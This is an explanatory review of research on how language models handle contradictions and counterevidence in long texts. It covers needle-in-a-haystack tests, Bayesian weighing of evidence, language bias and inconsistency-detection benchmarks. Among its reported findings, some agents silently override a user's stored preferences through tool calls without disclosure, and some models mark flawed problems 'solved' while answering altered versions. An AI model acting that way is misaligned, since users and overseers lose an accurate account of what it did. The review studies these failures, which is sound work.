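# How language models handle contradictions in long texts and rare evidence against their conclusions

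## What are contradictions and counterevidence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about documents that a user supplies. These documents now often run to hundreds of pages, and long documents frequently contain contradictions. Researchers have documented two recurring weaknesses in how models handle conflicting information. A model may read two statements that cannot both be true and answer as if it had read only one. It may also keep a confident conclusion after reading the single observation that counts against it.

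A maintenance file can illustrate both contradictions and counterevidence. Over several years, inspectors at a pumping station made twenty entries recording that a valve was sound and one, deep in the file, recording that it leaked. An engineer gives the file to a model and asks about the valve's condition, and the model replies that the valve is sound. That reply may be a bad mistake, but it may also be reasonable if the leak entry dates from before a repair, or if the inspector who wrote it often mistook condensation for a leak.

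The file is part of the model's context, the text that the model receives with a request. Models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Kurfalı and Östling put 5,000 English words at about 7,000 tokens in *Conflict Blindness*, their lecture slides on how models treat contradictory evidence. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take at once. A model also brings prior knowledge from training to the file, for instance that valves of this type rarely fail in their first ten years. Research papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

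### Real and apparent contradictions

A usable definition of contradiction has to exclude passages that only look incompatible. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding clashing rules in organisations' policies. It defines two clauses as contradictory if at least one situation falls under both and nobody in that situation could comply with both.

Their example of a false alarm is a university with one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff. The rules differ, but no employee belongs to both groups, so the pair fails the first part of the test. Two clauses that give different officials final approval of the same request pass both parts. A pair that Sami and colleagues found in the University of South Florida's regulations also passes both. One regulation lets the university dismiss non-permanent employees at any time and gives them no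 right to file a grievance. Another lets them file a grievance when the university has misapplied a regulation. If the university misapplies a regulation in dismissing such an employee, both rules apply, and the university cannot both hear the grievance and refuse it.

The second part of the test rules out some pairs that look like contradictions. Sami and colleagues give two different deadlines for the same form as a typical conflict, but an employee who meets the earlier deadline has usually met the later one too. The two deadlines contradict each other only if the wording excludes early filing or fixes the date exactly. Exceptions also cause false alarms. Policy writers often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next, so the rule, read alone, appears to contradict a clause elsewhere that the exception covers. The CLASH system therefore checks each suspicious pair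 together with the surrounding clauses.

The same test applies to statements of fact. Two factual statements contradict each other if they concern the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense, and cannot both be true. Reports of "sound" in March and "leaking" in June may both be true, because wear could explain the change. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for separating such cases when they built ContextConflict, a collection of 5,781 test items. In the temporal items, every statement was true at its own date. In the ambiguity items, the statements describe different people who share a name, such as a musician and a rugby league player both called Peter Cusack. In the granularity items, the answers are compatible and differ only in how specific they are, as when one doctor names a syndrome and another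 names the particular infection behind it.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless count all three as types of conflict, and together the three make up just over half of their collection. Most of those items would not be contradictions under the stricter test. These items test whether a model can sort out statements that seem to disagree, which is a useful skill, but a score on them does not measure how often a model overlooks two claims that cannot both be true.

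Contradictions also differ in how hard they are to spot. Yang and colleagues call a conflict explicit if a reader needs at most one step of inference to detect it, and implicit if detection takes at least two steps across different pieces of evidence. "The valve is sound" and "the valve leaks" conflict explicitly. An implicit conflict could arise from records that never mention a leak. One entry records that the valve was sound and stayed closed all week, another records that pressure in the pipe behind it rose overnight, and a drawing in an appendix shows that nothing else feeds that pipe. The reader has to infer that fluid entered the pipe, and then that it must have come through the closed valve, before the first entry looks wrong. Sami and colleagues use a related distinction in their tests. They rate a pair as obvious if it rests on direct negation or incompatible values, and as subtle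 if seeing it takes reasoning about scope, authority or implied duties.

### Conflict inside the text and conflict with prior knowledge

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey, sorts conflicts by where the two sides come from. A context-memory conflict is between the supplied text and the model's prior knowledge. An inter-context conflict is between different parts of the supplied text. In an intra-memory conflict, which requires no supplied text, the model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question because its training data were inconsistent. Researchers still use this scheme, for instance in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026).

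Kurfalı and Östling illustrate a context-memory contradiction with a document that gives Berlin as the capital of France. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but has ignored the document. Whether a user wants that answer depends on why the document and the model's prior knowledge disagree. Xu and colleagues identify two main causes: the world may have changed since training, or the document may contain misinformation. The model should follow the document in the first case but not in the second, so a fixed preference for either the document or prior knowledge can't handle both.

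Inter-context conflicts are common in ordinary material. Kurfalı and Östling cite an estimate by Semnani and colleagues that roughly 3.3 percent (±1.7 points) of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. The model often has no knowledge of its own that would settle such a conflict. Nothing in its training concerned this valve, so any grounds for preferring one entry over another have to come from the file, such as dates, inspection methods and who wrote each entry. Prior knowledge can still play a part, because a general expectation that such valves last can tip the model towards the twenty entries.

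### What makes an observation count against a conclusion

People call evidence "low-probability" in three senses, which may not all apply to the same piece of evidence. The leak entry is rare in the text, at one entry in twenty-one. It is also unlikely if the current conclusion is true, because inspectors seldom report leaks from sound valves. And before reading the entry, the model considered a leak improbable. Rarity in the text shows very little by itself. For example, an entry could be the only one in the file written in green ink, but the ink color would have no bearing on the valve.

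An observation that is unlikely if a conclusion is true is evidence against it only if the observation is more likely when the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from Triggs and Buckleton. A prosecutor in a child abuse case shows that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3 percent of children who have not suffered abuse do so. If 3 percent of abused children also rock, the observation is equally unlikely whether or not the child was abused, so it supports neither side.

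The likelihood ratio of a claim, given some evidence, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, is neutral if the ratio is exactly 1, and counts against the claim if the ratio is below 1. Counterevidence is an observation with a ratio below 1 for the current conclusion, which means it is more likely if the conclusion is false than if it is true.

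Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change in belief that the evidence warrants. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the odds of a hypothesis H are O(H) = P(H) / P(~H), and the rule is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose that a reader who has gone through the twenty entries is 95 percent sure that the valve is sound. The prior odds are 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. An inspector's entry then reports a leak. The inspector would report a leak with probability 0.02 if the valve were sound and 0.60 if it were leaking, so the likelihood ratio for "sound" is 0.02 / 0.60, or 1/30. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 19/30, or about 0.63. The probability that the valve is sound is the odds divided by one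 plus the odds, which is 0.63 / 1.63, or about 0.39. This single entry lowers the reader's confidence from 95 percent to about 39 percent, so the reader should now think a leak more likely than not.

Suppose the inspector is less dependable. Half the time, the probability of a leak report is 0.30 whether or not the valve is leaking. The other half of the time, the earlier figures hold. The overall probability of a leak report is then 0.16 if the valve is sound (half of 0.02 plus half of 0.30) and 0.45 if it is leaking (half of 0.60 plus half of 0.30). The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.45, or about 0.36, so the posterior odds are about 6.8 to 1, and the belief falls only to about 87 percent.

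The drop is so much smaller because the first report's strength as evidence depended almost entirely on false alarms being rare. Unreliability multiplied the chance of a false alarm by eight, from 0.02 to 0.16, while it lowered the chance of a true alarm by only a quarter. A model that reads the leak entry and still concludes that the valve is probably sound may therefore be interpreting the evidence correctly. A model can sometimes ignore rare evidence and still reach the right conclusion.

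The prior odds of 19 to 1 already account for surprise, the last of the three senses. A reader who also shrinks the likelihood ratio merely because the report is surprising counts the surprise twice. Shrinking the ratio requires a separate reason to doubt the source, such as the inspector's record.

The figure of 95 percent also needs checking, because it depends on counting the twenty entries as independent evidence. If the odds start even and each "sound" entry is twice as likely when the valve is sound as when it leaks, twenty independent inspections raise the odds that it is sound to about a million to one. The leak report, with its ratio of 1/30, lowers them to about 35,000 to 1. But if one inspector tested the valve and nineteen others copied the result, the twenty entries together only double the odds, and the same leak report lowers the probability that the valve is sound to about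 6 percent.

Courts have made this error. *Legal Probabilism* recounts the case of Janet and Malcolm Collins, whom a jury convicted of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles after a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard and a moustache to get odds of 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because such features tend to occur together. Language models have a related difficulty. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models discount redundant evidence to some degree once the context contains a conflict, but that repetition still shifts their answers.

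Overconfidence is a different fault from giving a new observation too little weight. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, for instance if it gives 95 percent confidence that each of a hundred valves is sound and only eighty are. Detecting overconfidence requires many answers, but underweighting can show in a single case. A model that moves from 95 to 90 percent after the first leak report has roughly halved the odds, when it should have divided them by thirty.

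The two faults need not occur together. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol to judge biological hypotheses as experimental results came in one by one. The models' stated probabilities were too low overall, yet the models changed them by more than the new results justified. A tendency to cling to conclusions must therefore be tested for in each kind of task, because it can't be inferred from a model's general level of confidence.

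### Four steps at which a model can fail

To handle the leak entry well, a model has to get through four steps.

1. Finding: the model locates the passage in the context and can make use of it.
2. Noticing: the model connects the passage with the statements it conflicts with, and registers that they are incompatible.
3. Weighing: the model gives each side the influence it deserves, considering how reliable and how independent the sources are.
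4. Reporting: the model tells the reader that the conflict exists.

A model still needs to report conflicting evidence when the majority is probably right. If the valve is 87 percent likely to be sound, an engineer about to rely on it would want to know about the 13 percent chance that it leaks, and might order an inspection to settle the question. Kurfalı and Östling use the term conflict blindness for giving a single answer from incompatible evidence without showing the conflict. They contrast it with hallucination, where nothing in the context supports the answer. Because a conflict-blind answer has some support in the text, a reader could check it against one of the twenty entries and find that it matches.

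An earlier study, *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023), divided the task into detecting a conflict, pinpointing the passages responsible and giving a distinct answer for each side. Models of that time detected conflicts well but did poorly at the other two steps. The study's division leaves out weighing the two sides, which matters whenever the user needs one best answer as well as a warning about the conflict.

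Experiments have shown that the steps can fail separately. In *MWE-ECL* (2026), models had to interpret a phrase in a long text that also contained a passage settling its meaning. In 175 cases, the passage went against the reading that DeepSeek V4 Pro otherwise preferred. The model could retrieve the passage in 98.9 percent of these cases but adopted the reading it supported in only 80.6 percent. Most of the loss therefore came after retrieval, but these figures don't show whether the model missed the incompatibility or gave the passage too little weight.

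A model can also notice a conflict but fail to report it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) put a conflict into every prompt and checked five models' reasoning traces and final answers for any mention of it. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict, and GPT-5.4 did so most often. Sometimes the reasoning mentioned a tension that the answer left out. In the most common pattern, though, the model followed the conflicting document and mentioned no conflict in either place, so the models seem not to have noticed most of the conflicts they failed to report.

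## Do models report contradictions unprompted?

People who give a model a long document usually ask about its subject and rarely ask whether it contradicts itself, so they will learn of a contradiction only if the model mentions it. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) tested whether models do. It adapted the needle test, in which researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and ask a model about it. In the adapted test, the text contained three statements that gave different answers to the same question.

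### Three answers in one document

The questions were about an invented name, Xaltruvia. Models had to give its capital, its genus, or the treaty that resolved the Xaltruvian conflict. Every text gave three different answers, Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth, each in a separate statement. Kurfalı and Östling made up these words too and checked that Google had no hits for them, so models could not answer from prior knowledge.

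The researchers placed the statements in Wikipedia text of about 7,000 tokens, in 1,764 different arrangements. A statement could appear once, twice or five times. The order of the statements, their place in the text and the distance between them also varied. The surrounding article did not always match the question, so a question about a treaty might come with an article on treaties or one on rock music. The model received the text, the question and the word "Answer:", with no warning of a conflict.

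The table shows how often each model named one answer, named several as plausible, or either declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | One answer | Several answers | Declined or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94.0% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
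| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 22.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |

Across all ten models, 82.6 percent of outputs named a single answer. According to the paper's abstract, models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty". That fits Gemma 2 9B but overstates the result for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, which gave more than one answer, or none, about a third of the time.

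The abstract also extends the finding to commercial systems, but the two OpenAI models in the table are small, cheap ones. Kurfalı and Östling also tried the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the best models in the study, on a small sample of the first 50 texts. Both consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one answer. The researchers then dropped these two models, citing their consistent behaviour and a limited budget.

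### Which answer the model gives

None of the three answers was correct, so a model that gave only one had no good reason for its choice. Kurfalı and Östling used odds ratios to measure what influenced the choice. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when only one condition changes.

Suppose a model has no preference among the three names, so each has a probability of one third. One name then appears five times instead of once. Among the eight open models, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest odds ratio for five appearances, 2.34. At that ratio, the repeated name becomes 2.34 times as likely as each of the others, and its probability rises to 2.34 / (2.34 + 1 + 1), or 54 percent. At the highest ratio, 63.05 for Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rises to 97 percent.

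Both ratios come from the probabilities the models assigned to each name in a baseline arrangement, where the statements appeared in a row at the start of an unrelated article. Other arrangements gave different ratios. When the article was on the same subject as the question, the ratio for Llama 3.3 70B roughly doubled to 5, while the ratio for Gemma 2 9B fell from 26 to about 8.

Repetition raised the odds both in these figures and in the models' written answers, but neither measure reliably ranks the models by susceptibility. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model, seems the most resistant in these figures. But among written outputs that named a single answer, its ratio for five appearances was 138, the second highest after Gemma 2 9B at 181. Overall, the name to which a model assigned the highest probability matched its written answer only 68 percent of the time.

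*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models generally favoured more credible sources when documents conflicted, but that repeating a claim could reverse this preference. Prompt instructions did not fully correct this.

The evidence on position is less clear. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* lists recency, a preference for whichever statement comes last, among the "strong and consistent" biases in its abstract. But its results section reports no general recency effect, and the figures support this. When the statements were placed at the start of a text, the odds ratio for the third and last statement against the first was 6.23 in Qwen2.5 32B but 0.12 in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the last statement had an advantage in one model and a large disadvantage in the other two.

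Many models did favour the last statement when the conflicting statements were spaced apart near the end of the text. Gemma 2 27B did so 96 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 80 percent, although Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no preference. This suggests that a statement's closeness to the question influences models more than its position after the conflicting statements. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence in the seven models they tested.

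Even the sound or spelling of an invented word made a difference. On geography questions, the odds ratio for Zequarith against Dralveth was 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.70 in Qwen2.5 3B. The subject of the question could reverse such a preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio for Fyrundell was 0.42 on geography questions and about 2.4 on biology questions. Kurfalı and Östling warn that a bias against unfamiliar terms may lead models to overlook important information in specialised fields. Their main experiment shows that an arbitrary feature of a word can determine which claim a model reports, but it can't show a bias against unfamiliar terms, because all three names were equally unfamiliar.

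The researchers reran parts of the experiment on four of the models with other invented names, with questions about economics and sport, and with France, Sweden and Italy as rival winners of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. Repetition again raised the odds of selection.

### Conflicting reports in two languages

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, ran the test on newer models using news articles. They combined real articles into texts of 1,000 to 25,000 English words and inserted two contradictory sentences, each in a different article. One sentence might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and the other John Ashwren. Each text mixed two of five languages: Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers asked every question in all five languages.

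The twelve models tested were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Command R7B, Ministral 8B, Mistral NeMo, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3 4B and Yi 1.5 9B. On the shortest bilingual texts, they gave both names in 85 of 28,800 answers, or 0.3 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in none of its 2,400 answers. Results were similar for texts in a single language.

At 25,000 words, the number of answers with both names fell to 27. The larger change was in answers with neither name, which rose from about 1 percent to 15 percent, almost entirely among the open models. Yi 1.5 9B found neither name in 1,316 of 2,400 attempts, while GPT-5.2 did so in only two. GPT-5.2 could therefore still find a name in the longer text, but it almost always gave only one.

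To test whether language affected the choice, Östling and Kurfalı built each text in two versions. In one, the Delcroft sentence and its article were in English and the Ashwren sentence and its article were in Chinese. The other swapped the languages but kept the order and content the same. A model that answered "Delcroft" to the first and "Ashwren" to the second had followed the English sentence both times, while one that answered "Delcroft" to both had chosen on some other basis, such as the name or its position.

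The models favored every other language over Russian at every text length. At 25,000 words, the pooled estimate puts the odds of favoring English over Russian between 7 to 1 and 38 to 1. The models showed no similar failure on texts entirely in Russian, so poor reading of Russian does not explain this. The Cyrillic script is also a doubtful explanation, because Chinese did well despite its non-Latin script.

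Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90 percent of cases. That figure appears to be wrong because they divide by 1,200 comparisons for each language pair, when 1,200 is the total for all ten pairs. Each language pair had 120 comparisons, from 24 matched pairs of texts and five prompt languages. For GPT-5-mini at 25,000 words, English won 93 of the 120 comparisons with Russian, and Russian won 4. Language therefore mattered far more in some cases than their estimate implies.

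Length also changed which languages did best. At 1,000 words, the pooled results put English ahead of German and Turkish and about level with Chinese. At 25,000 words, Chinese moved ahead of German and probably of English, though the range for the comparison with English just includes no preference. This pattern comes mainly from the smaller models. GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English at 25,000 words, with English winning 273 comparisons and losing 29, while Chinese won 81 and lost 160.

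The language of the question also affected which sentence GPT-5.2 chose. In cases where its choice between a Russian sentence and one in another language depended on the language, it chose the Russian sentence 67 percent of the time when the question was in Russian, and 9 to 20 percent when the question was in one of the other four languages. Two people who ask about the same documents in different languages may therefore get different answers, with no sign that the documents disagree.

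### Does the prompt cause the silence?

Both experiments used prompts that discouraged models from mentioning the contradiction. A prompt that ends in "Answer:" encourages a model to reply with just a name. The multilingual prompt also included the instruction "Answer with only the full name", so a model could not report the contradiction without disobeying. Models may sometimes have left it out because they were following the prompt.

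Östling and Kurfalı tested this by removing the instruction for two models. On texts of 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 answers with the instruction and in 1,113 without it. GPT-5-nano's count rose from 1 to 367. The instruction had therefore suppressed many reports, and the near-zero rates in the main experiment are weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 does with an open question.

But the objection explains only part of the result. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 still gave a single name 63 percent of the time on a text of 1,000 words, and GPT-5-nano did so 88 percent of the time. At 25,000 words, removing the instruction barely helped GPT-5-nano, which gave both names in 12 of 3,000 answers. The researchers report no such test of GPT-5.2 at that length. They ran all reasoning models at the lowest effort setting and caution that models might do better with more reasoning effort.

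Other experiments gave models more room to mention a conflict. In the multiple-choice part of *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, the prompt asked for a justification of two to four sentences before the answer, yet most responses did not mention the conflict between the document and the model's prior knowledge. In a second part, which used realistic writing tasks, the five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch themselves.

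A very small model may fail to report a contradiction even when explicitly told to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters two documents that disagreed and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so in 35.3 percent of 1,500 answers. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. Most people use far more capable models, so this figure is a poor guide to typical behavior.

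Some output formats have no place for a warning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how agents (models that work in steps and call software tools) handled conflicts between a user's stored preferences and the instructions in a skill file. In 887 of 1,383 runs, the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 98.8 percent of those runs it wrote no text alongside the call. Across all runs, the agent mentioned the conflict in 5.1 percent, stopped to ask the user in 5.9 percent, and disclosed nothing in 89.0 percent. In 70 percent of the 506 runs with some text, the agent named neither the contradiction nor the source it had overridden.

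### Conflicting instructions

Kurfalı and Östling point out that when a model does not mention a contradiction, its output alone does not show why. The conflict may never have registered in the model, may have faded during processing, or may have had less influence than factors such as repetition. Asking the model about the same conflict directly is one way to narrow down the explanation.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) did this with instructions. They told models to adopt two opposing personas at once, such as a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and gave neither priority. They then made ordinary requests, such as asking whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. In a separate test, they asked the models whether the two personas were compatible. They used eight pairs of personas and five small or mid-sized models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o-mini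 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| What the response mentioned | Asked about compatibility | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| The personas are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| A tension between them, but not incompatibility | 63% | 43% |
| No conflict | about 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models mentioned the conflict in some form in 96 percent of responses, compared with 50 percent of ordinary responses. They stated an incompatibility in 33 percent of responses when asked, compared with 7 percent of ordinary responses. Comparing the 96 percent with the 7 percent would exaggerate the gap, because the 96 percent includes milder remarks about tension.

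The models also took sides, answering mainly from one persona in 45 percent of the ordinary responses. Only 2 percent of responses declined or asked which persona to follow. Another 30 percent looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned towards one side, which a reader could easily miss if the tone was balanced. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62 percent of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer.

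These results only partly apply to conflicting evidence. Two personas can be blended, since a person can sensibly be bold about some things and careful about others, but two different people cannot both be a band's only original lead vocalist. The prompts also told the models to answer in the first person as a single person, so a model that stepped out of that role to discuss its instructions would have broken them. A direct question also draws attention to the conflict, so a correct reply does not prove that the model had noticed it while handling the ordinary request.

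A model's failure to mention a contradiction during a task is still only weak evidence that it cannot recognise one. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found a similar contrast when it gave six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, tax cases with contradictory facts. When the models only solved the cases, they withheld an answer at rates as low as 0 percent. Adding a separate check for contradictions raised the rate to between 70 and 83 percent in all six.

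### Models released since mid-2026

The newest model in either needle experiment was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. For later models, the closest evidence comes from short engineering problems. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. One problem in each pair could be solved, and the other contained a value or assumption that made it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version gives a gauge reading that puts the end 2.84 mm lower. The prompt did not warn of flaws, though every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

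Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Opus 5 rejected 23. Some slightly older models did much worse. Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. So the best recent models can catch a contradiction without a warning, at least when it blocks a calculation. Contradictions are harder to catch in a long document, because a model can answer from one sentence without needing the one that contradicts it.

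Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems, but all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would not. The same three models stated the flaw less often on a set of 20 simpler flawed problems, some of which had missing rather than contradictory data. They failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies, and 12 of those 23 did not state the flaw.

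The wording of the status field made a large difference. Yang and Wang later retested four Anthropic models and compared the original format with one that offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 flawed problems with the original format and all 30 with the new one. Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in three earlier runs with the original prompt, far more than the 12 in this run, so a single run can be a poor guide to how often a model will object.

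Both models solved fewer valid problems with the new format. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 30, down from 24, and wrongly rejected two. Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29. It rejected all 30 flawed problems with the new format, but it had already rejected 27 with the original.

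## Can models find contradictions when asked?

A user who suspects that a document contradicts itself can ask a model to find the contradiction. Models did this poorly in early tests. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, gave models 449 news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts with one planted contradiction each, and 442 without one, and asked whether each text contradicted itself. GPT-4 answered yes for only 8 percent of the contradictory texts, although the longest had only about 2,200 tokens.

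*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on whole novels. Its test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 recent books. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is nearly identical but contradicts the book. In one pair, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The best of ten models, GPT-4o, scored 55.8 percent.

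Evidence of progress on novels since then is indirect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 scored 100 percent on Fiction.live at 128,000 tokens. This suggests that later models can follow a novel, but the benchmark tests comprehension of long stories and does not measure how well models find contradictions.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on ContraDoc. It flagged 76.3 percent of the contradictory texts, but also 39.9 percent of the clean ones. When Li and colleagues used a similar prompt, which asked for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, GPT-4 flagged 39 percent of the contradictory texts and about 5.5 percent of the clean ones. GPT-4 was therefore about 7 times as likely to flag a contradictory text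 as a clean one, while GPT-4o was only 1.9 times as likely. The newer model caught more contradictions mainly because it flagged more texts overall, so each flag was weaker evidence of a real contradiction.

GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in 53.6 percent of the contradictory texts, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-4. The two studies used slightly different prompts and rules for matching sentences, so the comparison is rough.

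### Errors planted by financial experts

Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) tests newer models on a harder task with much longer documents. Its dataset, FIND, contains 500 documents, including government labour reports, company filings, bond disclosures and non-fiction books. Half are at least about 60 pages (35,000 tokens) long, and a quarter are at least about 130 pages. Financial experts inserted realistic errors into the documents, such as a total that no longer matched its table or a reference to the wrong figure. The models had to list every inconsistency in each document.

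The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each model found.

| Model | Labour reports | Presale reports | Quarterly filings | Bond disclosures | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 83 | 84 | 60 | 63 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 72 | 69 | 49 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 67 | 73 | 43 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 71 | 61 | 40 | 45 | 61 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80 | 53 | 47 | 37 | 39 | 51 |
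| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 48 | 36 | 25 | 31 | 43 |

GPT-5 found 64 percent of the errors, the most of any model in the original study. GPT-5.5, which came out after the paper was written, found 76 percent and did better than GPT-5 on every type of document, but it still missed two in five of the errors in bond disclosures. These are among the longer documents, and Kensho found that scores fell as length rose, though the types of document also differ in other ways.

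GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Kensho asked financial experts to judge a sample of these reports, and they confirmed more than half as real errors in the original documents. The share rose to two thirds when the researchers included passages that were merely confusing or ambiguous. In research papers, they judged about 70 percent of such reports to be right. On average, GPT-5 found about one previously unnoticed inconsistency per financial document and about three per research paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro found one in a draft of the FIND paper, where an appendix table was out of date.

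Because published documents already contain errors, a researcher who counts every report of an unplanted error as a false alarm will understate a model's accuracy. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms on ContraDoc could also be real contradictions, although Tan and colleagues did not check for this.

### The number of possible pairs

Finding a contradiction is harder than finding a fact, even for a model that can retrieve any sentence perfectly. A request to find contradictions doesn't specify what to look for, as a question about a fact does, and any two statements in the document might conflict. A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the pumping station's file, with 21 entries, has 210, and a set of policies with 1,755 clauses has 1,539,135. Doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

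Some implicit conflicts involve three statements, like the closed valve, the rising pressure and the drawing of the pipes. The same 1,755 clauses form about 900 million groups of three.

A model may not need to make all these comparisons to find contradictions. Sami and colleagues argue correctly that a model given the full text has no mechanism for working through them one by one, but a human editor looking for conflicting dates does not compare each date with every sentence about parking either. GPT-5.5 scored 76 percent on FIND, which shows that a model can find most planted errors without a list of pairs.

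Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 located the contradiction in 35.6 percent of cases when it had to decide whether one existed and then find it. Narrowing the search by giving it one of the two conflicting sentences raised this to 77.2 percent. But GPT-4 also reached 70.2 percent without that sentence when the researchers told it that the text contained a contradiction and allowed it five guesses. In texts this short, most of the difficulty seems to have come from GPT-4's tendency to answer that nothing was wrong.

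Longer texts show more clearly how hard the search is. Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, generated texts of up to 2,048 simple English sentences, or about 25,000 tokens, and paired each sentence with a logical formula. Vampire, a theorem-proving program, checked that each text was consistent and that an additional claim contradicted it. For instance, "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy" together contradict the claim that Mary is not rich, while a sentence about Nina's wealth is irrelevant. The program then removed the supporting sentences one at a time to confirm that the contradiction depended on each of them. The model had to name the lines that contradicted the claim, and because of these checks, each problem had exactly one right answer.

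Performance was already deteriorating at 128 sentences. At 1,024 sentences, when the contradiction depended on two lines, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini all scored 20 percent or less. The scoring gives partial credit, so a model that names one right line and one wrong line earns 33 percent on that problem. Yet these models score almost perfectly on ordinary needle-in-a-haystack tests of 32,000 tokens.

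Part of the difference comes from the surrounding text. Needle tests often fill the context with unrelated essays, which a model can easily ignore. Sileo's filler sentences came from the same generator as the evidence and repeated the same names and properties. The models often chose lines that shared words with the claim but did not contradict it. Scores were higher when Sileo used essays as filler instead.

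In another version, Sileo hid the claim somewhere in the text and asked the models to find the lines that contradicted each other. This was much harder, even with essays as filler, as expected from the pair-counting argument. These models all date from 2024 and were told to answer without explanation, so their scores are a poor guide to current models that reason at length before answering. However, Sileo saw little change in early trials that let models reason step by step.

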